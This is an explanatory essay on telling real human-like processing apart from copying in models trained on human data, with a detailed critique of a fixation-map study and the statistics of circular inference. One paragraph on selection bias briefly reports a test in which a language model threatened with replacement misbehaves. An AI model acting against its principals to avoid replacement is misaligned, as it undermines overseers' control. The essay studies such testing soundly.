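# How to tell whether a model trained on human data has learned human-like processing

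## The difference between copying human answers and processing like a human

Many AI models learn from records of human behaviour, such as the options people chose in an experiment, the places they looked in a photograph, or the chatbot answers they preferred. These models often show patterns familiar from psychology. A simpler explanation than human-like processing is that the model learned to reproduce patterns in its training data. Researchers sometimes take the patterns as a sign that the model handles information somewhat as people do, but this reasoning is circular when training on human data would have produced the patterns anyway. In practice, it is difficult to tell which cases are circular.

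Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, recruited 480 people to judge images of handwritten digits. For each image, a person answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9. About six people judged each image, and the researchers turned their answers into a probability distribution. Suppose all six say yes to 4, but three are also unsure about 9. If an "unsure" counts half as much as a "yes" and each person's answers are scaled to sum to 1, the image's label is 5/6 for 4 and 1/6 for 9. Small neural networks trained on labels of this kind mirrored human uncertainty, while networks trained on machine-generated labels did not.

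A person may hesitate over a 4 because the strokes at the top nearly meet. A network in the first group may have learned to detect the same ambiguity in the shape, or it may have learned some quirk of the pixels that happens to correlate with human doubt. Either way, it outputs 5/6 and 1/6 for the image.

### What models learn from people

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, a large set of numbers. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the targets. A base model is the model before training on the human targets. Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained model on a smaller, specific dataset.

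For label distributions, a natural loss is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With P(k) as the share that people gave to digit k and M(k) as the share that the model gives it, the formula is

D(P‖M) = Σ P(k) · log [P(k) / M(k)]

where the sum runs over the digits to which people gave some share. A model that puts 99% on 4 and 1% on 9 for the image above has a divergence of about 0.33 (in natural logarithms). A model that puts 5/6 and 1/6 has a divergence of zero, which is the lowest possible value. The formula contains P and M and nothing else. No term in it refers to the steps by which the model arrived at M, so two models that reach the same distribution by entirely different steps have the same loss.

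A human-derived target is anything recorded from people that a model learns to reproduce. The main kinds are these:

- Choices: which option a person picked on each trial of an experiment, as in the training data of Centaur, a language model that later sections take up.
- Ratings: a number that a person assigns to something, such as how natural a sentence sounds or how alike two pictures look.
- Label distributions: how a group of people divided over the right label for an item, as with the digits.
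- Fixation maps: maps of an image that show how densely people's gaze, or a stand-in for it, fell on each part.
- Brain recordings: the activity that a scanner or electrodes pick up while a person looks, listens or reads.
- Preference comparisons: which of two answers a person judged better, the usual raw material for training chatbots on human feedback.
- Human-written text: sentences that people produced, usually with the next word as the target.

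A model trained to reproduce human fixation maps can copy them just as it can copy choices, and a map carries only a trace of what happened in the person. It would therefore be a mistake to rely on the fact that fixation maps and brain recordings look closer to a process than choices do because they record something that happens while a person is still working out an answer.

Nearly every language model is trained to predict an enormous amount of human writing before anyone fine-tunes it on human choices or ratings. A human-like pattern in the fine-tuned model may therefore have come from the experiment data, or it may already have been in the base model.

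### Two questions in one phrase

Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, fine-tuned an image classifier on human fixation maps and found that one of its biases had reversed to match the human direction. Knights counted the results as further evidence that such training can shift networks towards more human-like processing strategies. Doubt about a result like this can be framed as a choice between absorption and representational change. Absorption, or copying, means learning to reproduce the statistics of the human targets, by whatever means, without the process that produced them in people.

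The contrast between copying human answers and processing like a human combines two questions. One is whether training changed the model's internals, meaning how it encodes information or routes it from one part to another. The other is whether the model now works in a human-like way. Training can change the internals without making them human-like, and a model that works in a human-like way may already have done so before training.

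| | Processing is human-like | Processing is not human-like |
|---|---|---|
| The inside of the model changed | Training moved the model towards the steps that people take | The model copies human answers by steps of its own, or has learned some target that has nothing to do with people |
| The inside of the model did not change | The base model already worked this way, and the human data added nothing | The base model is as it was, perhaps with a correction applied to its outputs afterwards |

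Copying sits in the upper right-hand cell. A network with fixed weights always gives the same probabilities for the same image, so if it used to put 99% on 4 and now puts 5/6, some of its weights must have changed. Copying therefore requires an internal change too, and evidence that the inside changed cannot rule out copying. For digits, a slight re-weighting in the last layer might be enough, with the earlier layers unchanged. In the fixation study, the training adjusted the weights that control the model's attention, and the human-like bias then appeared in maps of that same attention, so some change in routing was bound to happen.

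A substantial internal change does not have to be human-like either. The second set of images in the digit study consists of artificial digits that blend two numerals, with labels taken from another model's predictions. When people relabelled these images, the majority label changed for about a third of them. Networks could still learn the machine-made labels. On the images people disagreed about, the strongest of the three network designs matched those labels 88% of the time, compared with 57 to 59% when the same design was trained on human labels. The network trained on machine-made labels had certainly changed internally to match them, but towards a standard that people do not share. Pavlovic and colleagues found that such networks had difficulty modelling human uncertainty.

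The lower left-hand cell is easy to forget. If the base model already had the human-like property, finding it after fine-tuning doesn't show what the human data contributed.

### Three claims of rising strength

"The model has become more human-like" can mean at least three things, and a toy example separates them. In *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, Buller discusses an imaginary computer borrowed from the philosopher Owen Flanagan. The computer returns the inputs 1 through 5 unchanged, but returns 126 when given 6.

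Someone who has seen a machine respond to only the first five inputs could build a rival that returns whatever number it receives. The rival matches every response observed so far but fails at 6. Similarly, the weakest claim one can make about a model trained on human data is that it reproduces human statistics on inputs like those it was trained on. Testing on fresh images from the same collection guards against a model that has memorised individual images, but it does not show how the model handles different kinds of images.

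A better rival follows the rule (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4)(n−5) + n. For inputs 1 to 5, one of the brackets is zero, so the output is n. For 6, the product is 120, so the output is 126. The outputs for 7 and 8 are 727 and 2,528, and all of these match the original computer's. The corresponding claim about a model is that it has learned a rule that produces human patterns in new conditions. A digit network would support this claim if its uncertainty still resembled people's on letters, for example, or on digits seen through fog.

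Even when a pattern is strong and reliable, testing it under new conditions is necessary because it may come from the material being processed rather than from how the system works. In *What is Cognitive Science?*, Pylyshyn gives the example of a mysterious box that emits electrical pulses. A double pulse nearly always comes before a single one, except after a certain longer signal, when the order reverses. A program that reproduced this pattern would be easy to write, but it would tell us nothing about how the box works. The box is sending English words in Morse code, where a double pulse is the letter i, a single pulse is e and the longer signal is c, so the pattern is the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the box sends German with the same wiring, the pattern disappears, which shows that it came from the words being sent. A human-like bias in a model trained on human data could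 likewise come from the data.

The strongest claim is that the model reaches human answers by the human process, at a stated level of description. Flanagan's computer shows why this claim requires more than matching answers. Suppose the programmer reveals that the last part of the rule is "+ (2n − n)" rather than "+ n". The two versions give the same output for every input, so no test on new numbers can distinguish them, yet the computer goes through different intermediate states depending on which one it runs.

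Cognitive scientists call two procedures weakly equivalent if they give the same output for the same input, and strongly equivalent if they also go through the same steps. For any system that can run both procedures, Buller counts the steps as the same if every intermediate state of the first procedure has exactly one counterpart in the second, and whenever the first moves from one state to another, the second moves between their counterparts. The "+ n" and "+ (2n − n)" versions are weakly but not strongly equivalent.

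Flanagan thought it too strict to demand more than weak equivalence, and would accept either rule as an explanation of what the computer does. Buller objects that the two rules are incompatible hypotheses about the computer's intermediate states, so at most one is true. Buller's objection seems right here. Either rule is enough for someone who only wants to predict the next output, but the claim that a model processes information like a person is about its intermediate states and has to be defended as such.

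In 1966 the psychologist Saul Sternberg showed people a list of one to six digits for 1.2 seconds, waited two seconds, and asked whether a particular digit had been on the list. People took longer to answer when the list was longer, which suggests that they were searching through it. But the digit's position on the list made no difference to how long they took. On Buller's reading, people kept searching to the end of the list even after finding the digit. A search that stops at the right digit gives the same answers with less work. A model trained only on people's yes-or-no answers could learn either kind of search, or no search at all, and still give the same answers as people.

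Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, use the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring human-like mechanisms from human-level performance. They mainly criticise Centaur, but their reasoning applies to models trained on any kind of human-derived target. When a model is trained to agree with human responses, strong agreement is unsurprising, and many different internal organisations could have produced it. The inference is therefore weak, although a model that matches human responses could still work as people do.

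Strong equivalence has to be claimed at a stated level, because otherwise it is either trivial or impossible. At a coarse enough level, a person and a network both "look at the image, then answer", while at a fine enough level, one is made of neurons and the other of arithmetic on a chip. Da Pelo and colleagues recall a remark by Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener that the best material model of a cat is another cat, preferably the same one. Pylyshyn (1984), in *Computation and Cognition*, treats the choice of level as one of the hardest problems in the field, and borrows two warnings from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's work on human problem-solving. If the basic steps are too large, one of them may hide the processing that needs explaining. If they are too small, each step looks arbitrary, because the plan that determines it is visible only at a higher level. Pylyshyn's own rule is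 that a basic step should contain no further step that itself needs a psychological explanation. "Compare the digit with each remembered item, to the end of the list" is a claim at a usable level, whereas "processes digits like a human" is not specific enough to test.

How much of this matters depends on what people use the model for. A psychologist who uses a model in place of research participants, in an experiment that nobody has run on people, needs at least the second claim to be true, because the first covers only conditions like those already on record. Misra and Kim (2024), in *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models*, need less. They train language models on speech addressed to children, require them to reproduce known findings, and then use them to suggest hypotheses that must still be tested with real children. Claims that a model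 is interpretable in psychological terms need more support. Knights argues that once a model shows human attentional biases, the concepts that explain human gaze can also explain the model's attention maps. That holds only if the maps arise in a relevantly similar way; otherwise "prefers living things" describes the map without explaining it. The difference matters even more for models trained on human feedback. A chatbot that gives approved answers to the sorts of question its raters saw satisfies the first claim, but people who say that feedback has taught it human values usually mean that it will also act well in situations no rater has checked.

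## A worked case: a vision model trained on where people look

The fixation study by Knights, a single-author preprint from April 2026, is a useful case because the human-like bias it reports was absent before the model was trained on fixation maps, and because Knights raises the problem of circularity and tries to answer it. After training the image classifier on these maps, Knights checked whether three known habits of human gaze had appeared or grown stronger. People look more at living things than at other objects, look more at small objects than large ones relative to their size, and concentrate on a few places in a scene.

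### Where the human maps come from

The maps come from *SALICON* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2015), a dataset that records mouse movements as a stand-in for gaze. The researchers wanted far more data than laboratories could collect with eye trackers, which then cost between $30,000 and $80,000 each. They recruited people through an online marketplace for small paid tasks and showed them photographs that were sharp only around the mouse cursor. The rest of the picture grew blurrier with distance from the cursor, much as human vision does away from the centre of gaze, so viewers had to move the cursor to whatever they wanted to see clearly. For each viewer, the researchers discarded the half of the samples with the fastest cursor movement, then pooled the rest from 60 viewers per image and smoothed them into a map.

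The photographs come from COCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday scenes in which annotators have outlined and named the objects. Knights used 10,000 of them for training and reported results on another 5,000.

Jiang and colleagues checked the method on 700 photographs for which eye-tracking data already existed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the mouse maps predicted eye fixations with a score of about 0.86, compared with about 0.89 for other people's eye movements. *Saliency Revisited* (Tavakoli, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017), however, reported that mouse data from even 90 people predicted fixations less well than eye-tracking data from 15. People also looked at faces more than at moving things, but moved their cursors to moving things more than to faces. Tavakoli and colleagues concluded that mouse data are acceptable for training a model but less reliable for evaluating one.

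Knights used them for both, so "human" in the results below means where people moved a mouse. Knights concedes that this adds noise and perhaps some spatial bias, but argues that success with imperfect data suggests cleaner data would produce larger gains. That seems reasonable for random noise, but less so for systematic differences like the one between faces and motion, because a model would learn those too.

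### What counts as the model's attention

The classifier is ViT-B/16, a vision transformer from Google. It cuts an image of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of 768 numbers. It adds one extra vector, which will become a summary of the whole image. The vectors then pass through twelve layers. In each layer, self-attention updates every vector with information from all the others, in proportions that add up to one. These proportions are the attention weights, and each layer has twelve attention "heads" that compute their own sets in parallel. A feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, a classification head uses the summary vector to identify the object.

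The attention weights in the last layer are a poor guide to which parts of the image mattered, because by that point each patch's vector has absorbed information from many other patches. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout as a way to trace the information back to the input. Knights applied it as follows:

1. In each layer, average the attention weights over the twelve heads. The result is a table W, in which each row gives the shares that one vector takes from all the vectors.
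2. A layer adds what a vector gathers to what the vector already held. To allow for this, mix W in equal parts with the identity matrix I, which stands for a vector keeping its own content: A = 0.5W + 0.5I.
3. Multiply the tables of all twelve layers together: R = A₁₂ · A₁₁ · … · A₁.
4. Take the row of R that belongs to the summary vector. It estimates how much of the summary came from each patch.
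5. Lay the 196 patch values out on their 14 × 14 grid and enlarge the grid to the size of the image.

A model with two layers and two patches shows the difference. Suppose in the first layer patch 2 gathers only from patch 1, while the other vectors gather only from themselves. In the second layer, the summary vector gathers only from patch 2. From the last layer's raw weights, the summary appears to depend only on patch 2. Under rollout, the summary is half its own content and half patch 2's, and patch 2's vector is by then half patch 1. The summary's row is therefore 0.5 for itself, 0.25 for patch 1 and 0.25 for patch 2.

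Rollout seems to track what a model uses better in some cases than in others. Abnar and Zuidema blanked out input words one at a time in a small language model that predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural. In the last layer, rollout had a correlation of 0.71 with the effect of blanking each word, compared with 0.29 for raw attention. But in a model that judged the sentiment of sentences, rollout had a correlation of only 0.13 with another measure of each word's importance, hardly better than the 0.09 for raw attention. Abnar and Zuidema urge caution because the method makes many simplifying assumptions. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) likewise treats rollout as an approximation to how information spreads, distinct from the exact changes in the model's vectors. The calculation uses only attention weights, so it leaves out the content that the vectors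 carry and what the feed-forward networks do to it.

### The training and its control

Knights made a copy of the base model and froze everything in it except the self-attention weights, which are about a third of its 86 million parameters. The loss has two parts:

L = L_distill + λ · L_KL

L_KL is the KL divergence between the model's rollout map and the human map for the same image. It works as it did for the digits, with image locations in place of digit labels. Training on this term directly pushes the rollout map towards the human map.

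L_distill, the mean squared difference between the final summary vectors of the tuned model and the base model, penalizes departures from the base model. Since the frozen classification head reads only the summary vector, the model's answers should stay roughly the same as long as that vector does. Knights set λ to 1 without trying other values, to avoid adding a setting that could be adjusted to suit the result. The two terms are in different units, though, so equal weights do not guarantee that they had equal influence on training.

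Extra training on fixation maps might change a model's attention even if the maps had nothing to do with the images. Knights therefore trained a second copy as a control, in the same way but with the maps shuffled among the images, so that a photograph of a dog on a beach might come with the map for a kitchen. Knights attributes any difference between the tuned model and the control to the match between image and map. The shuffled maps still share the general features of fixation maps, such as the bias towards the centre of the picture that Jiang and colleagues found in SALICON.

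### What changed

The tuned model's maps fitted the human maps better than the base model's or the control's did on all five standard measures Knights used. The fit improved over the base model on every image, and most on images where the human viewers disagreed about where to look. Knights attributes this larger improvement mainly to the base model having had more room to improve on those images.

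To measure the biases, Knights calculated the attention density on each object. This is the share of the map's attention that falls on the object, divided by the object's area in pixels and multiplied by 10,000 for readability. A map that spread attention evenly would have a density of about 0.20 everywhere. Small objects cover less area than a 32 × 32 pixel square in the original photograph, and large ones cover at least the area of a 96 × 96 square. The object-size bias is the density on small objects minus the density on large ones, and the animacy preference is the density on people and animals minus the density on other objects. Entropy measures how spread out a map's attention is, with lower values for more concentrated attention.

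| | People | Base model | Shuffled control | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density on small objects | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Density on large objects | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Object-size bias | +0.030 | −0.007 | −0.0004 | +0.009 |
| Effect size (d) of object-size bias | 0.13 | −0.06 | near 0 | 0.07 |
| Animacy preference | +0.077 | +0.021 | +0.025 | +0.029 |
| Effect size (d) of animacy preference | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
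| Entropy (bits) | 14.99 | 15.42 | 15.41 | 15.38 |

Knights's argument rests mainly on the object-size bias. The base model favoured large objects, the control had no clear preference, and the tuned model favoured small objects, as people do. This comparison used 3,068 images, and the preferences of the base and tuned models were both clearly different from zero (p < 0.001).

They are also small. The effect size d is the average difference divided by how much the difference varies from image to image. If the differences follow a bell curve, a d of 0.07 means that small objects come out ahead in about 53% of images. The figure would be 55% for people and 48% for the base model. So the model went from slightly favoring large objects to slightly favoring small ones, and the human bias is also slight.

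Knights also reports much larger effects for the density on small objects alone, with a d of 1.12 between the tuned model and the base model and 1.41 between the tuned model and the control. But the density on large objects also rose, from 0.27 in the base model to 0.29 in the tuned one, so part of the rise on small objects reflects more attention on objects in general, and these effects don't measure the size of the reversal.

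The base model already had the animacy preference, and tuning increased it slightly. An evenly spread map would have an entropy of 15.61 bits, so all the models spread their attention quite widely. Tuning closed only about a tenth of the gap between the base model and people.

Whether people prefer small objects depends on how one measures it. Jiang and colleagues scored each object in SALICON by the highest value of the map inside its outline, and found that small objects were mostly less salient, apart from things people handle, such as surfboards and tennis rackets. They averaged over object categories, whereas Knights compared objects within the same image, so the two findings don't strictly conflict. But density does favour small objects in one respect. If everyone looks at the face of a person who takes up much of the image, the maximum inside the person's outline is high, but the average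 over the whole body is much lower.

An independent study found that vision-language models rely on large objects more than people do. In *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Perception*, Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026) erased objects one at a time from 307 photographs and measured how much this changed the descriptions given by people and by 19 models. This measures how much an object contributes to a description, not attention density, but the result makes it less likely that the base model's preference for large objects is peculiar to one classifier.

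Knights's figures for the tuned model all come from one trained model, and those for the control come from another. The statistical tests treat the images as the sample, so they show that this tuned model favours small objects across images, but not how much the bias would vary if someone repeated the training from a different random starting order. A few repeated runs would be very informative for a shift as small as 0.016 in the object-size bias. Knights also used the loss on held-out images to decide when to stop training, but does not state whether these images were among the 5,000 used for the results.

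### Accuracy, and a second kind of network

The tuned model classified images as well as the base model did. Knights tested it on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, on distorted versions of those photographs, and on ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual viewpoints and against unusual backgrounds. The Bayes factors in favour of no difference between the models were 222, 243 and 89. A factor of 222 means the data are 222 times as probable if the two models are equally accurate as under the test's alternative hypothesis. This is strong evidence that the training did not reduce accuracy, although the training penalized changes to the summary vector, which made that outcome fairly likely from the start. Knights's own explanation is that the frozen feed-forward networks hold the model's knowledge of objects, while attention acts as an adjustable filter over it.

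Knights then tried a similar procedure on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which processes an image by combining information from small neighbourhoods. It has no attention weights to adjust, so the attention maps came from Grad-CAM, a method that estimates which areas of an image support the network's answer. The training adjusted the last block of layers. The correlation between these maps and the human maps fell from 0.39 to 0.11, and accuracy on ImageNet fell from 80.3% to 68.7%.

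This is better understood as an attempt to extend the method to another architecture than as a replication, which is what Knights calls it, so the failure does not count against the result for the vision transformer. Knights takes the failure as a sign that the method needs a separate attention mechanism that training can adjust without damaging the rest of the network. That may be right. But training was supposed to lower the KL divergence from the human maps, and it rose from 0.90 to 1.86. Unsuitable training settings could also explain that, especially since Knights had cut λ to 0.01 and halved the learning rate for this network.

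### Knights's worry about circularity, and two replies

Knights acknowledges that the human-like patterns might be no more than copying, or "superficial distributional absorption", and offers two replies.

The model's preferences for living things and small objects were never explicit training targets. The loss compares two maps location by location over the whole image and has no term for living things or object size. Knights used the object outlines from COCO only after training, to measure the biases. It therefore describes these biases as emergent properties of the fixation signal.

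The other reply, which Knights considers more decisive, concerns the direction of the object-size bias. The base model reliably favoured large objects, which Knights calls an "anti-human" tendency, and after training it reliably favoured small ones. If the base model had started with a weak human-like preference, copying could have strengthened it, but Knights finds a reversal hard to attribute to absorption and concludes that the fixation maps induced "genuine representational change".

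The tuned model remained well below human levels on all three biases, and Knights does not conclude that it now attends as people do. Knights considers the difference qualitative as well as quantitative, because human attention has limited capacity and moves from one thing to the next, while the transformer weighs all the patches at once. Knights suggests that closing the gap would probably take both a different architecture and better human data.

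Both replies depend on what copying alone could achieve. The first holds only if a model is unlikely to pick up a bias from the maps when the loss doesn't include that bias. The second holds only if copying is unlikely to turn a small negative average positive.

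## Work out what the training alone would produce

A result can be more or less circular, and estimating how circular Knights's result is requires calculating what a model that only copied its training data would have shown. Simply calling the result circular, or denying that it is, doesn't settle whether the two replies are right.

### Circularity as a ratio of probabilities

Climate scientists face a similar accusation. They tune uncertain quantities in their models until the output fits past temperatures, and some of them worry that this fit cannot then count in a model's favour. The philosophers Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, examine the worry with a Bayesian account of evidence. On this account, an observation E supports one hypothesis over another to the extent that E is more probable if the first hypothesis is true. For a model trained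 on human data, let H be human-like processing and A be absorption. The quantity that matters is the likelihood ratio:

Pr(E | H) / Pr(E | A)

The odds on H against A after seeing E are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. Suppose someone initially thinks absorption is four times as likely as human-like processing, and the trained model then shows a human-like bias. If the bias had a probability of 0.95 under H and 0.90 under A, the ratio is about 1.06, and the odds against H fall only from 4 to 1 to about 3.8 to 1. A result with a probability of 0.60 under H and 0.05 under A has a ratio of 12, which would change the same starting odds to 3 to 1 in favour of H, even though this result is less probable under H than the bias was.

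An argument is circular in this sense when the ratio is close to 1 and the author has considered only the numerator. The numerator is usually easy to argue for because psychologists already know the pattern from people. The denominator is harder to work out because it depends on the training data, the loss and how well the model fits.

The ratio also compares only two hypotheses. Steele and Werndl distinguish support for one hypothesis over another from support for it over all its rivals together, which is harder to establish when nobody can list the rivals. For instance, a vision model might come to favour small objects because any further training pushes its attention towards the middle of the picture. Ruling out copying would not rule out this explanation.

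### Three mistakes that all go by the name of circularity

Some researchers test a model on the items it was trained on, but a flexible model can fit the noise in those items as well as any real pattern. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, give an example from decoding, where a classifier guesses from brain activity what a person was looking at. With 100 measurements per data point, a classifier that draws a flat boundary can perfectly separate 100 data points into two groups even if both come from the same distribution. Similarly, a digit network could show human-like doubt on its training images because it had memorised the labels, which a test on new images would reveal.

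A subtler mistake is to select data because they show an effect and then test for the effect on the same data. Kriegeskorte and colleagues analysed brain scans of people who judged either whether a pictured object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They used all the scans to pick out the spots in one brain region that responded differently to any two conditions, then trained a classifier on half the scans and tested it on the other half. The classifier appeared to identify both the kind of object and the kind of judgement with over 90% accuracy, but it did equally well when they replaced the scans with random numbers. Once they corrected the selection, accuracy on the real scans fell to about 75% for the kind of object and to chance for the kind of judgement. They found at least one analysis with this sort of flaw in 57 of the 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published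 in 2008, although they did not think that all 57 were wrong in their main claims.

The same thing can happen when researchers adjust a test until a model misbehaves. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a language model faces replacement. The researchers see no misbehaviour at first, so they revise the scenario until some appears. They then remove the threat of replacement and find that misbehaviour falls. It would probably have fallen even if the threat had no effect, because they chose the revised scenario partly because it happened to produce a high rate, and they didn't select the version without the threat in that way. To reduce this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tried out their revisions on random combinations of conditions. Researchers studying human-like bias make the equivalent mistake when they try several definitions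 of the bias and report the one on which the model looks most human. Here too, they can address the problem by settling on a definition and then testing it on fresh data.

Testing on new images does not help when the test measures a statistical pattern that the human training targets already contain. Suppose Knights's test images had no overlap with the training images and nobody had selected anything. The model would still have learned from 10,000 maps in which small objects presumably draw denser attention on average. The test images come from the same collection, and their human maps show the same pattern, so a model that had copied well would favour small objects in them too. Success on held-out images shows that the model has learned something general about where people move a mouse, and a good copier would learn this as well.

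*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) makes a related distinction between circular analyses of noise and circular analyses of existing knowledge. Its toy example is an ambiguous picture, almost certainly of a duck throwing back its head, that someone takes as evidence for a winged hare. More pictures of the same duck would look just as much like a hare, but the hare explanation has been tested only against one that leaves out ducks. Rubinov estimates that analyses of this kind have affected more than 3,000 studies in network neuroscience over a decade. Comparing a tuned model only with its base model has the same weakness, because it tests only against the explanation that nothing changed, and even a very small p-value on that test is not evidence for or against copying.

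### Whether training data can still count as evidence

One could try to avoid all this by refusing to count any data used to build the thing being tested. Philosophers of science have long argued about such a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) explains that they call evidence "use-novel" for a theory if nobody built the theory to fit it. On the strictest view, a theory gets no support from evidence it was built to fit. Ronald Giere defended this view on the ground that such facts "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis".

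Colin Howson's counterexample uses an urn with an unknown mix of black and white tickets. Someone repeatedly draws a ticket and puts it back, finds that 30% of the draws are black, and proposes that about 30% of the tickets are black. The draws suggested this hypothesis, and they also support it very well. Howson also pointed out that the draws could have come out differently, even though the hypothesis was bound to fit any result.

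John Worrall's position is less strict. In a passage that Steele and Werndl quote, he says that data used to construct a specific theory within an accepted framework support that theory but not the framework. In the urn case, the draws support the figure of 30% but not the assumption that the drawing was random. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013), Worrall argues against philosophers who think it matters whether the theory or the data came first. Applied to a trained model, his position would be that the human maps support one setting of the weights over others but not the idea that a network of this design attends as people do. Many sceptics about human-like models seem to hold a similar view.

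Steele and Werndl reply that the same data can be used both to tune a model and to support it. They compare two families of models, straight lines (y = αt + β) and curves (y = αt² + β), where α and β can each be 1, 2, 3 or 4 and the observations scatter around the line or curve. The probability of the data under a family is the average of their probabilities under its sixteen members, weighted by how plausible each member was beforehand. Suppose y is 3, 5 and 7 at times 1, 2 and 3, the scatter has a standard deviation of 1, and all members were equally plausible. The best-fitting line is y = 2t + 1, so the data tune α to 2 and β to 1. The data are also about 250 times as probable under the family of lines as under the family of curves, so they support the family of lines over the family of curves.

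Steele and Werndl discuss a study by Harvey and Kaufmann that used past temperatures to tune the cooling effect of aerosols, the small particles that pollution adds to the air. The study used the same temperatures to compare models that include natural influences on the climate with models that include only human ones. All the models that fitted well included natural influences, which is evidence for including them even though the study had also used those temperatures for tuning.

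The argument also applies to models of people, because claiming that a network processes information like a person offers it as a theory of people. Suppose one family of networks moves a narrow spotlight around the image, another weighs all the patches at once, and both are trained on human maps. If the spotlight family fitted better across its plausible settings, the maps would support it even though it was trained on them, so Worrall's rule seems too strong here.

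Knights's small-object bias is still weak evidence of human-like processing, because copying the human maps would make the bias about as probable as human-like processing would. If people had preferred large objects, the same training would presumably have strengthened a preference for large objects. A good fit to human maps means little when the network family is flexible enough to fit almost any map. The digit networks, for example, learned machine-made labels as well as human ones. The evidence would be just as weak if the maps had been used only once.

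Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that fitting a theory to known data is a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. This explains why held-out images matter for the modest claim that a model reproduces human statistics on similar inputs. Their point helps less with the claim that the model has learned human-like processing, because a model can copy human responses without overfitting.

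Steele and Werndl's later work only partly rejects the rule against double use. In *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science* (2016), they find that ordinary hypothesis testing can violate the rule, while cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model to part of the data and scores it on the rest, preserves parts of it. In *Model-Selection Theory*, they call the intuitions behind the rule "too crude". For deciding between copying and human-like processing, it seems better to look at the likelihood ratio directly.

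On any of these views, it is wrong to double count by multiplying likelihood ratios for pieces of evidence that are not independent. Steele and Werndl imagine a detective who suspects a rich visitor because of an earring at the crime scene. The detective must not then cite the earring as further confirmation. Knights reports improvements on five measures of fit and three biases, all calculated from the same attention maps. If a map moves towards the human map, most of these figures will improve together, so they should not count as eight separate confirmations.

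### The reply that nobody optimised the bias directly

The loss compares whole distributions, so it constrains every average that can be calculated from them, even though Knights is right that it has no term for animacy or object size.

Let P be the human map and M the model's map, each a set of shares that add up to one. Let f be any rule that assigns a number to each location, such as 1 inside a certain region and 0 outside it. The average of f under the human map is Σ P(i) f(i), and the gap between the two averages is

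Σ [P(i) − M(i)] f(i)

Let T be the sum of P minus M over the locations where P is larger. Both maps add up to one, so M exceeds P by the same total over the other locations. The gap is largest when P exceeds M only where f is highest and falls below M only where f is lowest. The gap is therefore at most T times the difference between the highest and lowest values of f.

It remains to connect T with the KL divergence D. Divide the image into the area where P exceeds M and everything else. Let p be the human share of the first area and m the model's share, so that p − m = T. Merging locations in this way can only lower the divergence or leave it unchanged, so D is at least

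d = p log(p/m) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − m)]

Hold p fixed and let m start at p and move away. At the start, both d and 2(p − m)² are zero. The slope of d is (m − p)/[m(1 − m)], and the slope of 2(p − m)² is 4(m − p). Because m(1 − m) is never more than ¼, d always climbs at least as fast. Therefore D ≥ d ≥ 2T², which gives T ≤ √(D/2), and

gap ≤ (range of f) × √(D/2)

This is a form of Pinsker's inequality, with D in nats (natural-log units). For the share of attention inside a region, f runs from 0 to 1, so a divergence of 0.02 nats allows a gap of at most √0.01, or 0.1, for any region. The same bound holds for an average over many images if D is the average divergence.

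A network can pick up a human bias even when the loss has no term for the property involved. For example, the digits 0, 6, 8 and 9 usually contain a closed loop, and the loss has no term for loops. But if the network's output for an image is within 0.02 nats of the human label, the total share it gives to those four digits must be within 0.1 of the share that people gave them. So if people tend to see loops in messy handwriting, the network will acquire a "human-like loop bias" that nobody optimised. The bias would be emergent in a sense, but it would not be evidence against copying.

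So the absence of an object-size term gives almost no support to Knights's case. People attended more densely to small objects than the base model did, and the loss penalised this difference wherever small objects appeared, whether or not anyone had labelled them as small.

The bound does not prove that copying produced this particular bias, though, and it becomes loose when the fit is poor. At a divergence of 0.90, Knights's figure for the convolutional network before tuning, the share inside a region could be off by as much as 0.67. Above 2 nats, the bound for a share exceeds 1, so it rules out no value.

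The bound is also loose when f has a wide range, as it does for density on small objects. For example, an image might have one small object of 160 pixels and one large object of 1,600, measured after resizing. For Knights's density measure, f is then 10,000/160 = 62.5 on the small object, −10,000/1,600 = −6.25 on the large one and 0 elsewhere, a range of about 69. Even at a divergence of 0.02, the bound allows a gap of 6.9, more than 200 times the human bias of 0.030. Guaranteeing a match to within 0.01 would require a divergence of about 0.00000004.

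The worst case would require almost all the misplaced attention to land on these two objects in exactly the wrong way, which would be atypical. But for this statistic, the bound doesn't determine how large a bias copying should produce at a given fit, so that bias has to be calculated directly.

### Calculating the prediction before training

Most of this calculation needs only the human targets and the base model, so researchers can do it before training anything:

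1. Fix the statistic. Write the code that measures the bias, and decide which images and objects count.
2. Run the code on the human targets, after putting them through the same processing as the model's outputs. Knights's model can only produce a 14 × 14 grid, in which each cell covers 256 pixels of the resized image, while a small object in a typical photograph covers fewer than 170. Reducing the human maps to the same grid and enlarging them again would show what bias a perfect copier of this design could have. It may be less than 0.030.
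3. Run the code on the base model. Copying should move the statistic from the base model's value towards the value in the targets.
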